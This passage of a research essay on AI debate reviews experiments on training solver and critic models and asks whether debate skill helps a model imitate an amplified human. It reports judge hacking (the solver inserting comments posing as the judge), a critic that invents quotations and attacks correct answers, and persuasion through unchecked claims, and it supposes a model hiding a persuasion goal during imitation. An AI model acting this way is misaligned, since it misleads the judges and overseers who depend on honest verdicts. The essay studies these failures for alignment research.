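| Judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between an unaided judge and the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is modest and comes from only a handful of training runs, and Kenton and colleagues say their statistics make it look more certain than it is.

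More importantly, after the peak Alice's reward kept rising without Bob while her answers got worse, but with him her accuracy stayed near its highest level. Developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't ruin the model if they go on too long.

Accuracy held up because the judge did. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing:

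MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts all of those plus 15 of the 25 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.58. If Alice learns to make the judge accept 24 of the 25 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.17, although the judge still classifies 76 of the 100 solutions correctly. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without Bob and stayed level for much longer with him.

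Without Bob, Alice used crude tricks, inserting comments into her solution that were written to look as if they came from the judge or from Bob. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In debate, Alice didn't develop this habit, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

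Kenton and colleagues also found no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared. A steady win rate can't rule it out, because two debaters who keep changing their strategies can still win equally often, so they made Alice play versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, then both levelled off. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and they compared only versions that were close together, so they might have missed a slow cycle.

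Training also overcame instructions to mislead. When prompted to give wrong answers, Alice did so at first, and her solutions sometimes mentioned the instruction. Later in training, she solved the problems despite the instruction, with about the same accuracy as without it. But a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal a model acquired in earlier training, and Kenton and colleagues leave testing against such a goal to future work.

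### How the critic cheats

The result depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words on Bob's criticism. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debaters will probably learn to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Irving and colleagues had also recommended short statements, to make it harder for a debater to manipulate a person. However, a limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

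Even with the limit, Bob didn't become an honest critic. His usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Prompting him to argue against Alice instead led to the same behaviour, since his reward was the same.

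The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then behaved worse, inventing quotations, accusing Alice of misreading the problem, and writing in capitals. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy nearly to the level she had achieved with the normal judge and no reply, but she used capitals and accusations too. More debate made up for a weaker judge here, but not because the debaters argued well.

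Kenton and colleagues describe a separate experiment from around the same time, with less capable models and easier problems. Solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with baseless objections. These two results are compatible. Suppose Bob's objections make the judge reject 90% of right solutions and 97% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then almost useless for telling which solutions are right. But Alice still wins 10% of the time when she is right and 3% when she is wrong, so training still pushes her towards right answers.

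Bob's dishonesty could matter even to a developer who only wants Alice's answers. Alice and Bob are the same network, so a habit of inventing quotations as Bob could carry over to what the model says elsewhere. Li and colleagues mention cases in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to act dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to programming. Alice's accuracy in mathematics didn't suffer, but this is little evidence of how honest she would be when nobody can check the answer.

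Leaving Bob untrained may remove the benefit of having a critic. Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic can help a judge assess solutions, but Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from one in early training runs, presumably because Alice learned to get past a critic that never adapted. Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment that imitated training by choosing the best of several attempts. In that experiment, adding a critic made the answers more accurate, but improving the critic by the same method added little.

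It may be hard to learn how to persuade a judge of the truth. In another test, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded him for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too random. Debate assumes that a debater who knows the truth can convince the judge of it, so this difficulty may limit what training can achieve.

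Another approach is to have a model check the critic. Li and colleagues point to work by Shao and colleagues (2025) on large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Alice also criticises Bob's criticism, but she does it to defend her own answer, and she can only gain what Bob loses. A model that reviews criticism doesn't need to take a side, so it could be rewarded for saying that the critic was right, which Alice never is. But developers would then need some way to know when the reviewer is right, whereas in debate they only need a verdict on who won.

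### Persuasion without an opponent

The most worrying evidence about persuasive models comes from settings where no opponent challenges the model's arguments. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that models learned to defend wrong answers with invented evidence when their human readers heard only one side. Kenton and colleagues got a similar result when they left out the opposing debater.

The same is true of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, they analysed 18,978 text conversations in which people talked to a human persuader, an AI system, or a chatbot that made small talk. In the first experiment, each persuader argued for a position on British policy, such as a proposed law, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved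 people 8.3 points more than small talk did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

The AI system still outperformed human debaters after they were coached with it. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

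Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of such claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months later, but this would help little in debate, where the judge gives a verdict straight away.

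These conversations can't show that lies would win a debate. The topics were matters of opinion, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake, and no AI system argued for the other side. In a debate, Bob could win by refuting one false claim out of the 37, provided the judge wasn't swayed by the other 36. Carro and colleagues found that people were less likely to abandon a right answer when they heard both sides, but those debaters had not been trained to win.

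Length mattered in both lines of research. A word limit kept Bob from overwhelming a model judge, and limiting both length and speed removed the AI systems' advantage over expert humans. Developers who train debaters for human judges should probably begin with short statements. Even then they would be guessing, because the judges in the training experiments above were all language models, and people may have quite different weaknesses.

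### From an equilibrium to a trained model

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues proposed a safety case based on debate, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), developers would fine-tune a pretrained language model through a debate process that satisfies the requirements of the theory. Buhl and colleagues didn't train such a system.

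The theory applies to debaters who have no better reply available, but reinforcement learning only rewards replies that the model actually tries. Suppose one objection would expose Alice's lie, but Bob has a one in a million chance of raising it in any debate. Over 100,000 debates, he has about a 10% chance of ever raising it. If he never does, training converges with Alice still lying, and from the outside this looks just like an equilibrium. A safety case would need evidence that the model had tried enough of the good replies, and that debaters who are only close to the equilibrium are still mostly honest.

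Guan and Hou tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, the version in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. Both debaters started from a one-billion-parameter model and debated questions about long stories. Guan and Hou trained Bob to estimate more accurately by penalizing the square of his error, so if he gave 90% to a false subclaim, the penalty was 0.9² = 0.81. Alice earned rewards for finding subclaims that Bob had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

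Guan and Hou report that training consistently failed. The debaters either exploited weaknesses in Bob's estimates or stopped saying anything informative. They conclude that training may be unable to find an equilibrium even when it has good incentives, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure.

The first conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for the second. The models were tiny and trained for at most 100 rounds. Even before training, Bob sometimes failed to state a valid probability, which the software recorded as a perfect score. A model that does this may be too weak to play the game at all. Bob's training also relied on stronger language models to label subclaims as true or false, and developers wouldn't have reliable labels for the questions that debate is meant to settle.

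The protocol may make training easier or harder. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to keep adapting to Alice's latest lie. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other debater does, so training keeps pushing each debater toward honesty even as its opponent changes. Li and colleagues say that this makes training much more stable in practice, but they didn't train any models to test it.

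In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, the training worked, but there is no proof that honesty is the best strategy for both sides in a game of one solution and one criticism. It clearly wasn't the best strategy for Bob, who received more reward for attacking correct solutions than for admitting that they were correct.

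## Does skill at debate help a model imitate an amplified human?

A person in the HCH tree checking a correct solution would say it was correct, so a model with Bob's habit of attacking correct solutions would imitate that person badly. But Bob also learned to notice skipped steps, which people in the tree would often need to do. Hubinger's plan to train on debate and imitation together depends on whether M picks up more of the useful skill than the bad habit.

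If developers eventually remove the debate reward, Hubinger wrote in his 2020 survey, practice at debate probably helps only if success at it is "highly correlated with good HCH imitation". He thought language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and tasks that reward human approval, such as debate, could be good candidates. He didn't propose a way to check the correlation, and nobody seems to have published a direct test since.

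Developers have more or less adopted the first candidate, since nearly every model they now train to answer questions starts as a language model. It is still unclear whether training on debate adds anything to language modeling.

### Transfer and agreement

"Correlated" could mean that practice at debate reduces the number of human answers a model needs before it imitates well (transfer), or that debate and imitation reward the same answers (agreement). Transfer doesn't require much agreement. Tennis players usually pick up squash quickly, even though a good tennis stroke is often a bad squash stroke. There can also be agreement without transfer, if a model has memorised winning answers that HCH would also give but learned nothing that helps with a new question.

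Hubinger explained that he wanted the best debate behaviour to be close enough to HCH that training on debate first would help with imitation later. That closeness probably makes debate training more likely to help, but doesn't guarantee it.

If developers anneal the debate reward to zero, only HCH scores perfectly at the end, even if the debates favoured other answers earlier. Whether the debate stage was worthwhile then depends on how well debate skill transfers to imitation. Transfer could even be negative, if M has to use human answers to unlearn Bob's habits. If developers keep some of the debate reward, disagreement between debate and HCH changes what the finished model says.

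The debate stage may also affect inner alignment after its reward is removed. Suppose debate training gave M the goal of convincing the human. M might then give the same answers as HCH throughout the imitation stage, so that the imitation loss wouldn't reveal this goal, and behave differently only with readers who were easy to fool.

On the other hand, Hubinger thought an added reward could help a lot with overseeing M if success at the extra task goes along with skill at oversight. In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues add that debate can help avoid emergent misalignment, in which reinforcement learning on one task makes a model behave badly in others. That is a reason to prefer debate over a more exploitable reward, but not over pure imitation, which has no such reward.

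### Three answers to one question

This hypothetical example illustrates what happens when developers keep the debate reward. A city asks HCH which transit system to build. HCH recommends the first design (A) 70% of the time, the second (B) 20% of the time, and building nothing (C) 10% of the time. In debates, A wins 60% of the time, B 75% and C 20%.

Developers train M to maximise

average win rate − b · KL(M‖HCH), where KL(M‖HCH) = Σ M(x) · ln(M(x) / HCH(x)).

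The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when M gives each answer x as often as HCH does, and it grows quickly when M favours answers that HCH rarely gives. The number b sets how much imitation counts. The best M gives each answer a share proportional to

HCH(x) · e^(win rate of x / b).

When b is 1, this comes to 0.7 × e^0.6 = 1.28 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.12 for C. Dividing each value by their total gives the shares.

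| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often HCH gives the answer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Debate win rate | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| M's share when b = 1 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| M's share when b = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.001 |

When b is 1, M is almost a copy of HCH. Below about b = 0.12, M recommends B more often than A, and as b approaches zero, it recommends B every time.

B may be the better design, and most of the people in the tree may have missed the reason. But a model that picks B over A no longer fully imitates HCH, which weakens Hubinger's reason for trusting the result.

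In this example, if answers are drawn from HCH at random, the correlation between how often HCH gives an answer and how often that answer wins is 0.21. That isn't high, but a higher correlation wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward by its correlation with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and defines reward hacking as training on the proxy that leaves the true reward lower than it is under that behaviour. In its traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a policy trained to raise average speed can do worse than typical human driving on the true reward.

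The same thing happens with the three answers if the true reward is the probability that HCH would give M's answer. The average true reward is 0.540 when M copies HCH exactly. Rewarding M for winning raises it to 0.544 when b is 1, which makes M's answers slightly more typical of HCH, but lowers it to 0.42 when b is 0.1, which makes them much less typical.

The way developers measure distance can matter even more than b. Suppose HCH gives a fourth answer, D, once in a million times, and D wins 99% of its debates. With the formula above and b at 0.1, M gives D about 0.003% of the time. But ordinary imitation training uses the reverse divergence, KL(HCH‖M), because it scores M by the probability M assigns to the answers HCH actually gave. This penalizes M heavily for leaving out an answer HCH often gives, but only lightly for adding one HCH almost never gives. If developers combine that loss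 with the debate reward and keep b at 0.1, the best M gives D 72% of the time. They could have measured the correlation on thousands of HCH's answers without ever seeing D.

### Skills the two tasks share

Skill at debate may transfer because a debater and a person in the tree both have to find the part of a problem that decides the answer. Bob did this in the dispute about primes, and a person with limited time would also want to know which part needs checking. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sophisticated model could even take over finding a useful subquestion for the human. Debating an opponent gives a model practice at finding the deciding part of a problem, so it should be good at choosing such subquestions.

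Both tasks also require comparing conflicting claims. If two copies of M give H different figures for the cost of the tunnel, H needs to work out which copy made the mistake. Both tasks also require explaining things to somebody who hasn't seen the details. A debater, for example, gets no reward for a correct objection that the judge can't follow.

In Hubinger's procedure, though, the debate reward trains the replies that M gives to H, while the imitation loss trains M to write the whole argument without H, so skill at the first task has to transfer to the second. M could learn to give H excellent advice and still be bad at deciding what to conclude.

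### Where winning and imitating come apart

Debate rewards M for choosing a position that is easy to defend. Suppose HCH would answer that the first design is probably better but that nobody knows how often the tunnel will flood. A debater may be more likely to win by recommending the second design, because its costs are more certain, even if its expected value is lower.

A debater may also have to argue for something it doesn't believe. In the version of debate described in Hubinger's survey, the second debater has to defend the second most probable answer. People in the tree don't have to do this, so when M imitates one of them, it needs to be able to say "I agree" and stop. Bob lost this ability during training while Alice's answers improved, so one role may match HCH much better than the other. Kenton and colleagues warn that two roles sharing one network may interfere with each other's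 learning, and that keeping them separate would need twice the memory. M's debating and imitating roles could interfere in the same way.

The most serious disagreement is about arguments that no human would have thought of. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* lists producing them as a benefit of adding debate. But if HCH would never find such an argument, a model that imitates HCH perfectly can't use it either, and annealing will remove it. If HCH would find it after a long search through the tree, debate can teach M to find it sooner. So debate helps imitation most when it finds arguments that HCH would find anyway, and in those cases it adds least to what HCH could do.

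### Evidence from related training tasks

The closest experiment is in *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained one model to solve mathematics problems alone and to respond to conflicting solutions. The model first writes eight solutions to each problem. The software takes one solution with the most common final answer and one with the second most common, shows them to the model in random order, and prompts it for a new solution. At both stages, the model gets +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one.

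The table compares this with training on solving alone. It gives accuracy averaged over four sets of competition and test problems. For the group figures, five copies read each other's solutions, answered again and voted.

| Model | Alone: trained on solving | Alone: trained on both | Group: trained on solving | Group: trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 30.8% | 32.3% | 33.6% | 35.8% |
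| 4 billion parameters | 51.1% | 52.4% | 52.9% | 57.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | 52.7% | 56.3% | 53.6% | 61.6% |

Practice at comparing solutions made all three models better at solving problems alone, but the gain depended on which solutions they compared. When the software picked the two solutions at random, the mid-sized model's accuracy when working alone fell slightly, to 50.6%. The joint method also trained the two larger models on as many second-stage solutions as first-stage ones, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice.

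This is encouraging for transfer, because choosing between two conflicting answers is a large part of H's job. But the "debate" here had no judge and no winner. Both stages rewarded correct answers, so Liu and colleagues removed the conflict between rewards that makes real debate risky. Their models also became better at mathematics, which isn't the same as becoming more like an amplified human.

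*HumanLM* (2026) trained models to predict how particular users would respond in various situations. Models that simply learned to reproduce users' words did worst. They copied the users' tone well, but they wrote too much and often expressed the opposite opinion. Models did better when the training rewarded them directly for matching the user on things like opinions, and their response scores improved by 16.3% on average. The failure of plain copying looks very much like that of the weak imitator that copies an answer's confident tone and leaves out its reasoning, and the improvement suggests that a reward can help. But *HumanLM* rewarded models for resembling the person they were imitating, which a debate reward does not do.

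Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, measured how well 45 language models could predict the percentages of people who give each answer to a question, using 20 datasets that range from moral dilemmas to economic games. Their score is based on the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of percentages:

score = 100 · (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, equal shares)).

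A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that treats every answer as equally likely scores 0. The best model in 2025 scored 40.8. If we apply the formula to the three answers about the transit system, with HCH in place of the people, M scores 91 when b is 1 but only 1.6 when b is 0.1. So a model can give HCH's favourite answer 44% of the time and still match HCH almost no better than equal guesses would.

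Hu and colleagues found that larger models predicted people better, and that the scores correlated strongly (0.939) with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Debate may therefore make a model a better imitator if it makes the model more capable in general. However, giving models more time to reason before answering didn't help. Instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests, improved predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions where people are divided. Hu and colleagues attribute the worse predictions to the model's answers becoming less varied. Debate training might well make answers less varied too, since it rewards a model for settling on whatever wins most often. This wouldn't matter much for the number of primes below 16, but it would for the choice between two transit designs, which depends on what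 people value.

### How far training moves a model

If the debate stage moved M far from human behaviour, the imitation stage would have to move it back. Recent comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning moves models less than one might expect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, either by reinforcement learning or by copying written solutions. Among versions that had become equally good at the new task, those that learned by copying had lost more of their older skills, such as general knowledge and following instructions.

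A curve based only on how far the trained model diverged from the original on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in the loss among the language models, and 96% in a small test with images of digits. In that test, a network had to show whether a digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct choice, so the network could keep the one closest to what it already did. A network trained by copying had to reproduce one arbitrary set of correct labels. When the researchers instead chose the labels closest to the network's existing behaviour, copying preserved more than reinforcement learning did.

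*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller shifts and less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between shift and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger shift didn't always mean more forgetting.

This evidence suggests that, in Hubinger's proposal, developers might do better to train M to imitate the amplified human first and add debate afterwards, because reinforcement learning tends to find a good solution near where it starts. M would then be more likely to settle on a way of winning that resembles HCH. The final imitation stage might also erase skills, because it trains M on words that somebody else wrote. M should lose less skill if it stands in for H most of the time, since the target would then be close to what M already produces.

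But the rewards in those experiments were for completing a task successfully, and no opponent was looking for new ways to win. Without Bob, Alice learned to impersonate the judge in nearly every solution, so reinforcement learning can clearly teach a model strange behavior when that behavior is rewarded. Shenfeld and colleagues also cite studies in which reinforcement learning carried over to related tasks better than copying did. Kenton and colleagues noticed a similar pattern with their AI judge. The reward on new problems stayed much closer to the reward on training problems than it did when they rewarded correct answers directly. They don't know why, and doing well on new mathematics problems is very different from imitating a person.

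### An experiment that would measure both

Researchers could test Hubinger's condition with a small, fixed version of HCH, in which one person consults three others, then answers a question by choosing from a short list and giving a reason. In real amplification, the target improves along with M. Keeping it fixed would let researchers measure how much of any change in M's imitation comes from debate.

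Researchers would need to choose the questions carefully. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a task for debate experiments can be so simple that ordinary training on human feedback already handles it well, or so complex that current models can't make any progress on it. Decisions based on a long file of documents, such as choosing between two transit designs, might fall in between. The researchers should know the answers to some of the questions.

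Suppose they record 4,000 trees for training, one per question, and another 20 trees for each of 200 test questions. If each person spends ten minutes, the 8,000 trees take about 5,300 hours, or just under three years of one person's work. To save labor, a language model with written instructions could play the people in a trial run, but the results would then be about imitating that model.

To measure transfer, the researchers would take several copies of one model and prepare them differently:

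- One gets no extra training.
- One trains on debates about other questions.
- One trains for equally long to convince the same judge without an opponent.
- One trains for equally long on mathematics problems with known answers.

Each copy would then learn from 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and finally all 4,000 recorded trees, and the researchers would compare how well it predicts the test trees at each point. The last two copies would show whether any benefit comes from debate itself or just from more reinforcement learning. Another copy could skip the extra training and choose which recorded trees to learn from. In the discussion of *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger suggested that this kind of active learning might be good enough without a full reinforcement learning objective.

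If the untrained copy reaches a certain loss after 2,000 trees and the debater reaches it after 1,200, debate saves 800 trees, or about 530 hours. If people had to judge 1,000 debates at ten minutes each, that would take about 170 hours and reduce the saving to about 360. The whole loss curve matters, because a debater could be ahead after 250 trees and behind after 4,000.

To measure agreement, the researchers would hold debates about the answers to the test questions and compare each answer's win rate with how often the 20 trees gave it. They would have to repeat this as the debaters improve, since an answer that wins against a beginner may lose against an expert. They would also train some copies on both signals at once, with different values of b, and check how much their answers change. Where they know the right answer, they could tell whether the debaters departed from HCH's answers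 because HCH was wrong or because the judge was.

Twenty trees per question are enough to find common answers but not rare ones. An answer that HCH gives 1% of the time would be missing from all 20 trees in about four cases out of five. If a debate-trained copy gave such an answer, the researchers couldn't tell whether a human would ever have said it. They could show it to a new tree and ask, but that would measure approval instead of imitation.

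Researchers could also use the same copies for a first test of whether debate training has a lasting effect. They would take a debater and a copy without debate training, both at the same imitation loss, and ask them the same questions again with a note saying that the reader already prefers the second design. The note might change people's answers a little too, so the people in new trees would also have to see it. If the debater moved towards the second design much more than the people and the other copy did, it would probably still be trying to win.
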